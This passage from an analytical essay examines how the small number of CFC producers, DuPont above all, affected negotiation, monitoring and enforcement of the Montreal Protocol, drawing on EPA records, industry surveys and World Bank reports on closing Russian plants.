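For most of those years the leading producers used their ability to organise to resist controls. In the mildest example, the research panel, the companies shared the cost of studies that would benefit all of them if the ozone theory proved wrong, and they asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. The research was real, and Andersen and colleagues credit the industry's money (eventually at least $20 million) with speeding up later work on the Antarctic ozone hole. But CFC makers also bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and Andersen and colleagues describe behind-the-scenes efforts to discourage federal funding for ozone research.

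The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls to other uses and ultimately to ban the chemicals. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of the main producers and their customers.

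The EPA's plan stalled, but it is hard to say how much the Alliance contributed. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public had largely lost interest once the spray cans were gone. Maxwell and Briscoe think an industry lobby was no longer needed to hold off further rules.

European producers seem to have had more influence on their governments. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on a book by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, says the European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, followed its industry's position in the talks. Andersen and colleagues call Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), obstructionist. They add that European aerosol companies denied having alternatives to CFCs while selling CFC-free spray cans in the United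 States.

The Community had its own rules from 1980, including a freeze on production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12. In the preamble to *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991), the Council of the European Communities conceded that these controls had been "of limited effect".

### What changed by 1986

Low profits, often the first reason given for DuPont's change of position, made the company readier to give up CFCs. But like the number of firms, they do not explain the timing of the change, because profits had already been low for years. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the American spray-can market collapsed in the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give its large customers deep discounts.

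Three things changed in the mid-1980s. CFC production was growing again, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost spray cans. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and although researchers still disagreed about its cause, it drew more public attention than a slow decline in average ozone ever had. Stricter American law also began to look likely, as EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, concluded that strict domestic rules were coming unless the industry acted first.

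In June 1986 Steed and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, reviewed the science using the new production figures. Their models and assumptions were much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. In almost every scenario they ran, growing CFC production caused a significant loss of ozone. They recommended holding output at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

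DuPont let the Alliance announce support for international limits first and followed in September. Its position statement that month maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But it said scientists couldn't name a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades, so it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions in the meantime. DuPont supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention and estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if there were an incentive to make them.

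The important condition was a commercial incentive to develop substitutes. Falkner reports that DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and found several that worked. The company stopped looking because customers would not pay more for them while ordinary CFCs remained on sale.

### The commercial reasoning

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, but in much smaller volumes, because many users would recycle or switch to something else. Sales revenue would still rise if sales volume stayed above a fifth of the old level at five times the price, or above a tenth at ten times.

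Revenue isn't profit, of course, and the substitutes cost more to make. In 1987 an international team of experts assembled by the EPA put their production cost at three to five times that of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues. Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at $1.50 a kilogram, which barely covers its costs. It replaces them with 40,000 tonnes of substitutes that cost four times as much to make, or $6.00 a kilogram. (DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with one group of substitutes.)

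| | Price per kilogram | Yearly sales | Left after production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | $1.50 | $150 million | about nothing |
| Substitutes at 5 times the price | $7.50 | $300 million | $60 million |
| Substitutes at 7.5 times the price | $11.25 | $450 million | $210 million |
| Substitutes at 10 times the price | $15.00 | $600 million | $360 million |

The company had to pay for research and new plants out of the last column, and Maxwell and Briscoe write that each substitute needed hundreds of millions of dollars in capital. If production costs reached five times those of CFCs and the price rose no further than that, nothing would be left. So the plan was risky, but attractive to a company whose existing product made so little money.

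Demand for substitutes also depended on governments. No refrigerator factory would buy a substitute at $7.50 when it could buy a CFC at $1.50, even though the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price. An American ban would have forced American customers to switch, but ICI and the French company Atochem could still have sold cheap CFCs everywhere else. DuPont had already seen this happen with spray cans. DeSombre explains that American companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones they otherwise expected, and that international rules would also create foreign demand for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont backed the treaty only because American officials could assure it that the text would give European producers no advantage.

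Joseph Glas ran the Freon division and signed the 1986 statement. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes him as saying that $3 billion of CFCs were sold worldwide, that regulators were about to eliminate 70% of this, and that the market potential was therefore "tremendous".

Greenpeace also quotes a 1990 remark by Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, that the industry supported the protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The dates fit DuPont's account better, because CFCs had been on sale since the 1930s and the basic patents must have lapsed long before 1986.

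### DuPont's own account

DuPont's managers said that they had followed the science, and their best evidence is the sequence of events in March 1988. On 4 March the chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The senators had reminded him of the company's promise in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if the chemicals proved harmful. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter at high latitudes. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out all CFC production. Its own analysts had calculated that ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

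DuPont reversed its position within three weeks of its chairman's letter and nine days after a scientific report, so it was probably reacting to the report. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, later testified to Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week.

He may well have been right, but that leaves the question mostly open. As Maxwell and Briscoe point out, DuPont had worked out the finances in 1986 and had been moving towards substitutes ever since. Its managers knew that the panel's findings would soon bring tighter regulation, and that the announcement would push customers to speed up their own plans. One vice-president argued that another producer would take the credit if DuPont didn't act first. ICI's Mike Harris was unmoved by the news, since everyone in the business knew by then that CFCs would eventually be phased out.

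DuPont's 1986 decision is harder to explain by science alone. In 1980, the National Academy was predicting a 16% loss of ozone, and DuPont responded by organising a lobby. In September 1986, DuPont wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. Its explanation was that world CFC production had stopped growing in the late 1970s, which seemed to leave time to wait for better evidence, and that by 1986 production was growing again. That is a reasonable argument for capping output, but it doesn't explain why the company then defended its chlorine-containing substitutes against the environmental groups that wanted to ban those too.

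The two accounts can both be true. The scientific findings largely explain when DuPont acted, particularly in 1988, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why acting was tolerable for the company. Neither explanation so far involves the number of producers.

### One company leaves the common front

DuPont's change of position may have made negotiation easier because the industry had few producers. Falkner writes that the company "single-handedly destroyed" the united corporate front against international limits. Governments might not have noticed one firm changing sides in an industry of several hundred.

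DuPont had little commercial power over its foreign rivals, who had their own regional markets, but it could undermine their main argument. As late as 1986 the Alliance was telling the public that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. Once DuPont, the largest producer, estimated that they would take about five years, governments that wanted limits no longer had to accept the industry's claim that limits were impossible. The estimate was believable because DuPont had the laboratories to make it and, until then, good reason to deny that alternatives were so close.

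The other producers did not readily follow DuPont. Steed tried to persuade them through the trade association, but the Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to use it against them. In January 1987 they accepted global limits on production only if these allowed some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Governments therefore signed while at least one large producer still opposed the treaty, which suggests that persuading DuPont was not enough to persuade the whole industry.

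"Single-handedly" also slightly overstates DuPont's role in the United States, since DuPont had spent months persuading its customers in the Alliance and waited for them to speak first. A company also doesn't have to be one of a few producers to break with the rest of its industry. Johnson Wax did much the same in 1975, when it was one of many companies that filled spray cans. Both firms were large and well known, and both had direct knowledge of whether the alternatives worked.

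DuPont's later promise to stop production would not have ended the supply of CFCs either. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* described DuPont hurrying to open a plant for alternatives before the end of the year, while some users worried that their existing equipment would have nothing to run on. One interviewee, who hoped governments would not go beyond the 50% cut, suspected that other companies would keep making CFCs and fill the gap. Without a stricter treaty, that was a realistic expectation.

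### Who could expect a share of the new market

To expect a profit from replacing CFCs, producers had to believe that they would be the ones selling the substitutes. The structure of the industry seems to have supported that belief. The new chemicals needed difficult engineering, large research budgets and expensive plants, so a producer could expect few competitors. Each of the major companies also planned to specialise in certain compounds, which would limit competition further. Maxwell and Briscoe call the large producers "joint winners" of the treaty.

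Small CFC producers could not expect to gain from a phase-out. A company like Racon, the smallest American CFC maker, had little prospect of developing several new chemicals at once, and producers in developing countries had even less. Of the twenty or so companies that made CFCs, perhaps half a dozen could expect to gain. The producers' support depended on how many companies would be able to make the substitutes, which can be very different from how many made the original chemical. If the replacement for CFCs had been cheap and simple, as it was for many spray cans, five CFC producers would have had no more reason to welcome a phase-out than five hundred. Some users did bypass the producers' substitutes, which made the new market smaller than DuPont had planned.

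The companies expected to share a market for substitutes, but they competed over how to divide it. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company, and raced ICI to begin commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine. According to Falkner, DuPont and Atochem also invested in HCFCs, which contain chlorine but deplete ozone less than CFCs, while ICI put more of its effort into chlorine-free HFCs. By the early 1990s, most European governments were pressing for an early end to certain HCFCs and the United States was more reluctant, nearly the reverse of their positions on CFCs before 1987. With so few companies competing, each government could easily see which rule would favor its own.

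### Spray-can bans against capacity limits

National industries had shaped the talks this way for years. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC spray cans. American producers had lost that business in the 1970s, so the ban would have cost them little at home, but spray cans were still the largest use of CFCs in the European Community.

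The Community instead wanted to limit production capacity. Such a limit does not restrict output until companies run their plants close to full capacity. A producer using 75% of its capacity could increase its output by a third before reaching the limit. In a paper for the February 1985 talks, the European Community (1985) listed its rivals' options in a table and noted that none of them restricted uses other than aerosols. Each side wanted the other to adopt a rule that it already had itself. The Vienna Convention, agreed a month later, included neither rule.

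The Community's objection was still a good one. D. M. Ambler, an official at Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, set out the economic case in September 1986 in *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*. If a government bans CFCs in one product, demand in other products can grow until total emissions return to their previous level, as happened after the American spray-can ban. A limit on total production or consumption leaves the market to find the cheapest reductions. Ambler also favoured such a limit because CFCs had far fewer producers than customers, and large companies can generally adapt to new rules more easily than small ones. The small number of producers therefore affected what kind of rule governments chose, whether or not it made them more likely to adopt one.

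By December 1986 the Community's position had begun to shift. In a discussion paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986), it accepted that controls should be tightened and proposed doing so in stages. The final treaty limited total production and consumption, as the Europeans preferred, but cut them by half instead of leaving room for growth. Politicians later disagreed about who deserved the credit. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), a British minister, Colin Moynihan, said that Britain had urged the Americans to move from specific bans to overall controls. An opposition member suggested that Britain had argued for smaller cuts than even the Community wanted, which is compatible with Moynihan's claim.

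### Terms written for known factories

Some details of the treaty show how closely negotiators could fit it to an industry they knew. A company facing a 50% cut may prefer to close one plant and run another at full output rather than run both at half capacity. If the plants are in different countries, separate national production limits are an obstacle. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, deals with this as "industrial rationalization", which it defines as the transfer of production from one party to another for economic efficiency or to make up for a plant closure.

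Any country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by their effect on ozone, could transfer production to another party or receive it, as long as the two stayed within their combined limits. Suppose one country made 20,000 tonnes in 1986 and its neighbour made 80,000. After the 50% cut, they could make 10,000 and 40,000. If the first country's only plant couldn't cover its costs at half output, it could close and the neighbour could make all 50,000 tonnes.

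Larger producing countries had less freedom. They could exceed their limits by up to 10% of their 1986 production, or 15% once the 50% cut applied, for such transfers or to supply developing countries. A country that made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could therefore make at most 65,000 after the cut.

The clause was useful to companies with plants in several countries, such as DuPont and Atochem, and also within the European Community. The Community could meet the consumption limits jointly, but the production limits applied to each member state, and seven of the twelve made CFCs. Governments had nearly failed to agree on letting the Community meet even the consumption limits jointly. The Los Angeles Times' *Impasse Broken; Formal Approval Due Today* reported from Montreal that the American delegation feared some European countries might ignore the treaty if the Community joined as a single economic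 unit. New Zealand proposed the compromise, under which the Community could take overall responsibility only if all twelve members ratified.

Having few producers made such terms simpler to negotiate. Negotiators could write them because they could find out which factories existed and which companies might want to combine them. This would have been much harder with several hundred producers. Ambler, however, had already described another way to get the same result, without knowing anything about individual plants. If production permits are tradable, a high-cost factory can sell its permits to a low-cost one, whoever owns them. Tradable permits would have needed more administration, and governments would have had to agree to let them cross borders.

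Concentration among countries also made it easier for a single country or bloc to block the treaty. The American delegation at first wanted the treaty to take effect only when countries responsible for 90% of the world's CFCs had ratified it, which would have protected American companies from foreign competitors whose governments stayed out. But any government or bloc responsible for more than a tenth could then have kept the treaty from taking effect. The delegates settled on a threshold close to two-thirds, which raised the share needed to block the treaty to about a third.

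### The reply to the timing objection

The dates are consistent with the view that the number of producers mattered. On this view, having few producers gives the leading firms more influence over negotiations, whatever their position. This made a treaty harder to reach while those firms opposed limits, and easier once DuPont supported them. The small number of firms would then explain why DuPont's change of position had such a large effect, and DuPont's reasons for changing would explain the timing.

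Suppose, for illustration, that governments sign a treaty when political support for it reaches 60 points, and that public concern alone provides 50. If four large producers can add or subtract 20 points, support is 30 when they oppose the treaty and 70 when they favour it, so governments sign once the producers switch to supporting it. If a scattered industry can add or subtract only 5 points, support stays between 45 and 55, and governments don't sign even when the industry favours the treaty.

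Now suppose public concern provides 70 points. Opposition from a scattered industry lowers support to 65, and governments still sign the treaty. Opposition from the four large producers lowers support to 50, and governments don't sign. On this reasoning, a concentrated industry can delay a treaty that a scattered one could not have prevented. Anyone who uses the reply to credit concentration for the 1987 treaty should therefore be ready to blame it for some of the delay before then.

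It is uncertain how much blame the small number of producers deserves. Having few producers may have magnified the industry's influence only modestly in the United States, where they failed to prevent the spray-can ban despite a well-financed campaign, and where lower scientific estimates of ozone loss did as much as lobbying to end the EPA's plans in the early 1980s. The case is stronger in Europe, where governments adopted their industry's proposal for capacity limits and held to it for years. The argument also assumes that the leading firms act together, but by September 1987 DuPont and Atochem were on opposite sides. Part of the industry's influence therefore cancelled out, and much of the remaining push for a treaty must have come from elsewhere, including the ozone hole and the threat of American law.

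### Testing the substitutes together

The producers cooperated most successfully after they had agreed to the treaty's aims, when they tested CFC substitutes for toxicity, a job none of them wanted to do alone. DuPont estimated that substitutes would take five years, including the time for these tests. A small change to a molecule can make it more dangerous, so the tests had to cover everything from the effects of a single large exposure to cancer over an animal's lifetime.

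Michael Derelanko, a toxicologist at Allied-Signal, the second-largest American CFC maker, explains in *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* why it would have gone badly if each company had tested substitutes on its own. Only a limited number of laboratories could run long inhalation studies, and several substitutes would have competed for them at once. The chemicals weren't yet in commercial production, and in some cases making enough for a test cost more than the test. In late 1987 the producers set up the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing, in which they pooled their existing data, shared the cost of new studies and gave every member the results. By the time Derelanko wrote, the fifteen participating companies had committed about $25 million, at $3–5 million per compound, and had run more than 100 tests in over fifteen laboratories.

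Divided equally, $25 million comes to less than $1.7 million a company, much less than DuPont was spending on its own research. The members could easily see who was paying, and many had worked together on the research panel since the 1970s. They also had to protect their secrets, because the impurities in a sample can reveal how a company makes the chemical, so each firm gave its list of impurities to an independent accounting firm, which combined the lists before the toxicologists saw them. Hundreds of companies could have paid for the same programme through a levy, but organising it would probably have taken longer, and the phase-out could go no faster than the tests. The Scientist reported that the companies expected shared testing of HCFC-141b to produce results in five years instead of six or seven.

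## Did having few producers make the limits easier to monitor?

Once governments had agreed to cut CFCs, they needed a figure for each country's output and a way to spot errors in it. Having few producers helped with both, but mainly when a government was monitoring its own industry. Officials in Washington could check DuPont's output in detail, while nobody in the West knew what the Soviet Union was making. The evidence on monitoring is better than the evidence on the negotiations, because the American regulator compared the alternatives in writing before it chose one.

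### Why the treaty counts production and trade

McDonald says negotiators chose upstream control, which limits a substance where companies make or import it, because emissions were hard to measure. CFCs do their damage when they reach the air, but measuring those emissions would have meant following the chemicals into foam factories, leaking car air conditioners and scrapped refrigerators.

Limiting production suits CFCs because nearly all the CFCs that companies make eventually escape. Production predicts total emissions well, though not their timing. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes in a year. Spray cans use 60 tonnes and release them within months, while refrigerators use 40 tonnes and leak 2 tonnes a year for twenty years. The country emits 62 tonnes in the first year and the other 38 over the next nineteen. Ambler called the stored chemical a bank and warned that it would keep leaking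 even after an outright ban.

The method works less well for a chemical that may never escape. Halons sit for years in fire-extinguishing systems, many of which never go off. In 1987 the halon industry was looking for ways to track the chemical from production to release, so that governments could limit emissions instead of production. The treaty partly allowed for this by letting countries subtract whatever they destroyed by approved methods, but the parties had not yet approved any.

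### Working out one country's figure

The treaty's limits on production and on consumption (production plus imports minus exports) both apply to a weighted total for the five CFCs. An invented country that makes three of them might report these figures, in tonnes:

| Chemical | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption | Weight | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 1.0 | 32,000 |
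| CFC-12 | 50,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 42,000 | 1.0 | 42,000 |
| CFC-113 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 16,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 94,000 | | 90,000 |

Weighted production is 40,000 + 50,000 + 8,000 = 98,000 tonnes. If these are the 1986 figures, the 50% cut limits the country to producing 49,000 tonnes and consuming 45,000. It can produce the full 49,000 only if its exports exceed its imports by at least 4,000. It can choose its own mix of CFCs within those limits, so making 800 fewer tonnes of CFC-11 would allow it to make 1,000 more tonnes of CFC-113.

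The calculation requires nine quantities, three for each chemical. Calculating the same country's emissions would require a leak rate for every kind of product containing CFCs and a guess at how many of each were in use.

The count leaves out chemicals inside finished goods. A country that buys refrigerators already filled with CFC-12 adds nothing to its consumption, because the CFC-12 counts toward the total of the country that filled them. The count also leaves out recycled CFCs, which were counted when they were first made, and CFCs that a factory uses up in making another chemical, since those never reach the air.

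### How the United States chose its method

In December 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered everyone who had made, imported or exported the controlled chemicals in 1986 to report the quantities within 30 days. In the order, printed in Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1987), EPA estimated that seven firms had produced the CFCs and halons covered by the order and that fewer than 20 had imported or exported them. But EPA was not certain that it knew every firm, so it issued a public rule instead of relying on letters to the ones it knew.

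EPA planned to allocate allowances in proportion to what each company had made or imported in 1986, so a company that didn't reply could lose its claim. Companies could also gain by exaggerating, which is presumably one reason EPA asked for production logs and customs papers to back up the figures.

On the same day EPA published its proposal for carrying out the treaty and compared it with several others.

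| Option | Firms EPA would deal with | EPA's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Give allowances to past producers and importers | 15 to 20 | Windfall profits for those firms |
| Auction the allowances | Any bidder, with checks on producers and importers | Uncertain prices and doubtful legal authority |
| Give allowances to direct buyers of CFCs | About 10,000 | The work of the first allocation |
| Ban some uses and require cleaner equipment in others | Many thousands, mostly small | Paperwork, and growth in the uses left alone |

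EPA also considered charging a fee on CFCs without a cap, but rejected the idea because more firms than expected might pay the fee and continue as before.

The option in the last row was EPA's usual way of controlling pollution. Ambler had argued the year before that regulators generally do a familiar job more cheaply, and that administration costs less when there are fewer companies to regulate. In the American case, familiarity favored the usual method, but EPA chose to regulate fewer companies. It had some idea of what the usual method would involve, because its cost study had divided CFC and halon users into 82 applications and examined over 650 ways of reducing use of these chemicals.

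This is strong evidence for upstream control, but weaker evidence for concentration than it looks. EPA was comparing about 20 producers and importers with about 10,000 buyers. If there had been 200 producers and importers, upstream control would still have involved a fiftieth as many firms as giving allowances to buyers. The administrative case required far fewer producers than users, which is true of many manufactured chemicals, rather than only five CFC makers.

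Giving allowances to so few firms also had a drawback, because a cap raises the price of CFCs and the allowance holders collect the increase. EPA estimated that between 1989 and 2000 the holders, mostly chemical manufacturers, would gain $2.0 billion to $5.7 billion this way. The estimated cost of cutting CFC use itself over the same years was only $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion. (Both are present values in 1985 dollars, and each range depends on how quickly users adopted the cheap ways of cutting back.) EPA worried that the profits might slow the introduction of substitutes if CFCs became more lucrative than the substitutes.

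An auction, or a fee combined with the cap, could have sent most of that money to the Treasury. Neither would have made monitoring much harder, because inspectors would still have compared the output of the same few factories with the allowances their owners held. The obstacle was that EPA wasn't sure Congress had given it the power to raise money this way. It did propose to charge allowance holders for the cost of running the system, including staff time and office space, in a single payment before each control period.

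EPA issued its final regulations to implement the treaty in August 1988, according to Hoffman and Wells in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*. Federal Register (1995) shows that the basic design was still in place. Producers received production allowances, and both producers and importers received consumption allowances. Companies used up these allowances as they made or imported the chemicals, and could trade them within limits.

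### Checking a factory's books

A company that wants to exceed its allowance can under-report its output, so a regulator needs something to compare the report with. In the 1987 proposal, EPA leaned towards asking for daily records of production and raw materials at each plant, along with the temperature and pressure in the main reactor and the names of customers. Companies would keep these records for four years and send in monthly summaries. EPA thought the burden would be small because manufacturers already recorded their production once a shift.

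Raw materials are useful because chemistry fixes the proportions. A plant makes CFC-12 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrofluoric acid:

CCl₄ + 2HF → CCl₂F₂ + 2HCl.

By molecular weight, making a tonne of CFC-12 takes about 1.27 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 0.33 tonnes of hydrofluoric acid. A plant that used 12,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 3,300 tonnes of acid should therefore have made about 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12. If it reported only 8,000, about 2,500 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 660 tonnes of acid would be unaccounted for.

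The company might answer that the missing acid had gone into HCFC-22, which the treaty didn't yet limit and which some plants made alongside CFCs. But HCFC-22 starts from chloroform, so the company would have to show purchases of chloroform to match. EPA's list of records included both chloroform and HCFC-22. (No plant converts its raw materials perfectly, so a small discrepancy proves nothing.)

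If a company failed to keep its records, EPA could assume that the plant had run at full capacity for the missing period. This rule removes any advantage in missing records, but it requires knowing each plant's capacity, which is a modest amount of work when there are only a handful of plants.

Exports needed a separate check, because a company could earn extra consumption allowances by shipping CFCs abroad. A producer with production allowances for 12 units and consumption allowances for 10 could make 10, export 2, receive 2 more consumption allowances and then make the last 2. EPA proposed to grant the extra allowances only after the shipment had arrived. Otherwise a country could ship CFCs on the last day of the year and leave them out of its own consumption, while the importing country wouldn't have to count them until the next year. EPA also asked for access to the forms that traders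 filed with the customs and commerce authorities, so that it could compare dates and quantities.

Even with all these checks, firms could exploit the timing of the limits, which applied to fixed years. A firm with an allowance of 1,200 tonnes could make all of it in the last six months of one year and another 1,200 tonnes in the first six months of the next. It would have made 2,400 tonnes in twelve months without breaking either year's limit. EPA considered checking every month whether a firm's production over the previous twelve months was within the limit, but proposed to start with fixed years and reserve the stricter test for firms that caused problems.

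### The industry's own count

Producers were voluntarily collecting some of these figures long before governments asked for them, through a Chemical Manufacturers Association survey that tracked changes in the market. McDonald reports that output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked at 812,522 tonnes in 1974, fell below 600,000 in 1982 as spray cans disappeared, and had risen back to 806,476 by 1987. A voluntary survey of about twenty companies, many of which already funded research together, was probably much easier to arrange than one of several hundred.

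The survey's published figures were not enough to run a treaty on. EPA complained that they were aggregated and left out most of the eight controlled chemicals. An allowance system requires production figures for each company, and the survey was partly meant to avoid revealing those.

The survey's American total for 1986 agrees closely with the sum of the allowances that EPA later published, but both numbers came from the same companies' books. The agreement suggests that the companies gave the accountants and the government consistent figures, but it can't show that those figures were accurate.

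The larger weakness was the lack of good data on countries outside the survey. In 1989, McDonald's table for the Soviet Union still gave an estimate for 1975. McDonald thought world production in 1987 would probably have passed the 1974 peak if the total had included the Soviet Union, China and other countries that didn't report. In the survey, the two years differ by only about 6,000 tonnes. The trade association's estimate for the Soviet bloc, 120,000 tonnes in 1981, could easily have been wrong by several times that difference.

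The Soviet Union is evidence against the idea that having few producers makes monitoring easy. The state owned the entire CFC industry, so production was as concentrated as it could be, yet other countries could see less of it than of any other large producer's. Having few producers makes it easier for a government to collect figures if it wants to collect and share them, but it doesn't help other countries obtain figures that a government withholds.

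### National reports and company secrets

Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol made governments responsible for reporting. Each party had to send the treaty's secretariat figures for its production, imports and exports of each controlled chemical in 1986, or its best estimates, and then new figures every year. DeSombre explains that the secretariat prepares a report for each meeting of the parties on how they are carrying out the agreement. The secretariat had no inspectors, so the accuracy of its figures depended on governments, which in turn relied on companies.

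Trade figures can be partly checked, since one country's exports are another country's imports. EPA planned to compare American importers' reports with what other governments reported to the secretariat. Production figures can't be checked against another country's records in this way. The best outside check on them is to measure CFCs in the air, which is how scientists later noticed illegal production of CFC-11. That method works the same way however many companies there are.

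Having few producers made it harder to publish the figures. Companies treat their output as secret, and a published total hides each company's figure only if enough companies contribute to it. In 1986 DuPont made all the CFC-115 in the United States, so a national total for that chemical would have been DuPont's output. Only DuPont and Allied-Signal made CFC-113. Allied-Signal made about 22,000 tonnes, so from a published total of 80,000 it could have worked out that DuPont had made about 58,000. If there had been ten producers of similar size, each could have learned very little about any one rival from the total.

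European governments probably faced this problem more often than the US government did. Western Europe had only about eight producers, and seven European Community countries produced CFCs, so several of those countries must have had only one or two producers. The association published a single figure for the whole Community. Combining the five CFCs into one weighted total hides the mix of chemicals, but in a country with one producer it still reveals roughly how much that company produced.

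In 1989 the parties agreed that the secretariat would keep a country's data confidential if the country asked, and would combine it with other countries' data before publishing. The secretariat could therefore see figures that researchers, campaigners and rival companies could not. This probably did little harm to official monitoring, but it gave outsiders fewer chances to spot a mistake or a lie.

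The United States, by contrast, eventually published how much each company had made, at least for 1986. EPA let companies mark their data as confidential when they submitted it, but it planned from the start to publish the allocations for comment, and it later listed each company's production in the regulations. Tradable permits are hard to allocate in secret, because a firm that wants to dispute its share needs to know how EPA divided the total.

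### Few companies, or few factories and ports?

The number of companies in an industry is a poor guide to how much work an inspector has. An industry with one company might have 300 small plants, while an industry with 30 companies might have ten large ones. The second is less concentrated but much easier to monitor. Ambler observed that the industries using CFCs had more companies and more manufacturing sites than the industry making them.

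The CFC industry had few producers and few plants, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. The two numbers can also change separately. When Atochem bought Racon in 1989, the number of American producers fell, but the purchase by itself closed no plant, so inspectors had as many reactors to check as before.

Features of the chemical also made monitoring easier, and would have done so whoever owned the plants. CFCs don't occur in nature, so they have to be made in chemical plants. They need particular raw materials, and most carbon tetrachloride went into making them, so a regulator could also check the supply of raw materials. If fifty companies had owned the American plants, EPA could still have compared raw materials with output at each plant, though it would have had more monthly reports to read.

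Having fewer companies made some of the monitoring easier, because EPA had fewer accounts to keep and fewer trades to approve. It issued allowances to whole companies, which could move production among their own plants, so it had to add up each company's output and record every trade.

Importing CFCs, unlike producing them, requires no plant. The rule EPA issued in August 1988 covers any person, company or government body that produces, imports or exports the controlled chemicals, not only firms already in the business. There were few importers in 1986, partly because freight was expensive relative to a chemical that sold for less than $2 a kilogram. EPA forecast in the Federal Register notice that the limits would add between $2.21 and $5.48 to the price of a kilogram by 1994. At those prices, freight would matter much less, and far more people would have a reason to import CFCs.

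## Did having few producers make the limits easier to enforce?

Having few producers is said to have made the limits easier to enforce because governments knew which companies to punish for exceeding them, and a newcomer could hardly start making CFCs unnoticed. Both points were roughly true in the United States, but enforcement faced harder tests later in other countries. After industrial countries were due to end CFC production in 1996, much of what remained came from Russia, China and India, where foreign donors paid the producers to close. Meanwhile, smugglers carried CFCs into countries that had restricted them, and after 2012 unlicensed producers began making CFC-11 again.

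The treaty gave nobody the power to punish a company, so national governments had to deal with companies that broke the law inside member countries. The treaty's own measures, described in a booklet that UNEP published in 2012, applied to countries. A committee of government representatives reviewed each country's data, and if a country missed a limit, the committee agreed a plan with it and looked for support to carry the plan out. Member countries also had to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. By 2012 every country had joined, and nobody had ever needed to enforce the trade sanctions.

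### Seven Russian companies

Western analysts could only guess at Soviet CFC output in the 1980s, but a decade later they had a list of plants. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) counts seven Russian companies, each with one site, that together could make about 140,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons a year. Their output peaked at about 118,000 tonnes in 1990 and fell to about 15,900 tonnes by 1997, partly because Russian manufacturing as a whole had shrunk. The 1990 peak makes the American trade association's estimate of 120,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for the Soviet bloc in 1981 look reasonable, and its assumption of 18% yearly growth after that look far too high.

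Almost nine-tenths of the capacity was idle, but the plants were still standing. Russia held nearly half of the CFC capacity outside the industrial countries that complied with the treaty. Closing the plants mattered more than their output suggested, because their owners could have restarted them if prices rose.

The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) says donors decided to pay because refrigerator and spray-can makers in Russia and neighbouring countries had little reason to convert their factories while cheap Russian CFCs were on sale, and the producers would keep supplying them. Russia couldn't draw on the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries, because it counted as an industrial country under the treaty. Ten donor governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, provided the money instead.

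The donors planned to divide $24.7 million among the seven companies according to their capacity, current output and plans for closing. Each company first described its plant, down to the serial numbers of equipment and the stock of spare parts, and explained how it would put the plant permanently out of use. Outside experts reviewed these plans. Each company would receive 30% of its money once all seven had signed agreements, and the other 70% only after inspectors had confirmed that all seven plants were closed. A company that resumed production would have to repay its grant, and the Russian government would owe repayment if anyone in the country made the chemicals again.

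With equal shares, each company would have received about $3.5 million, of which $2.5 million depended on the final inspection. A company that kept its plant running would have lost its own $2.5 million and held up nearly $15 million due to the other six, so they would all have had good reason to press it to shut the plant down.

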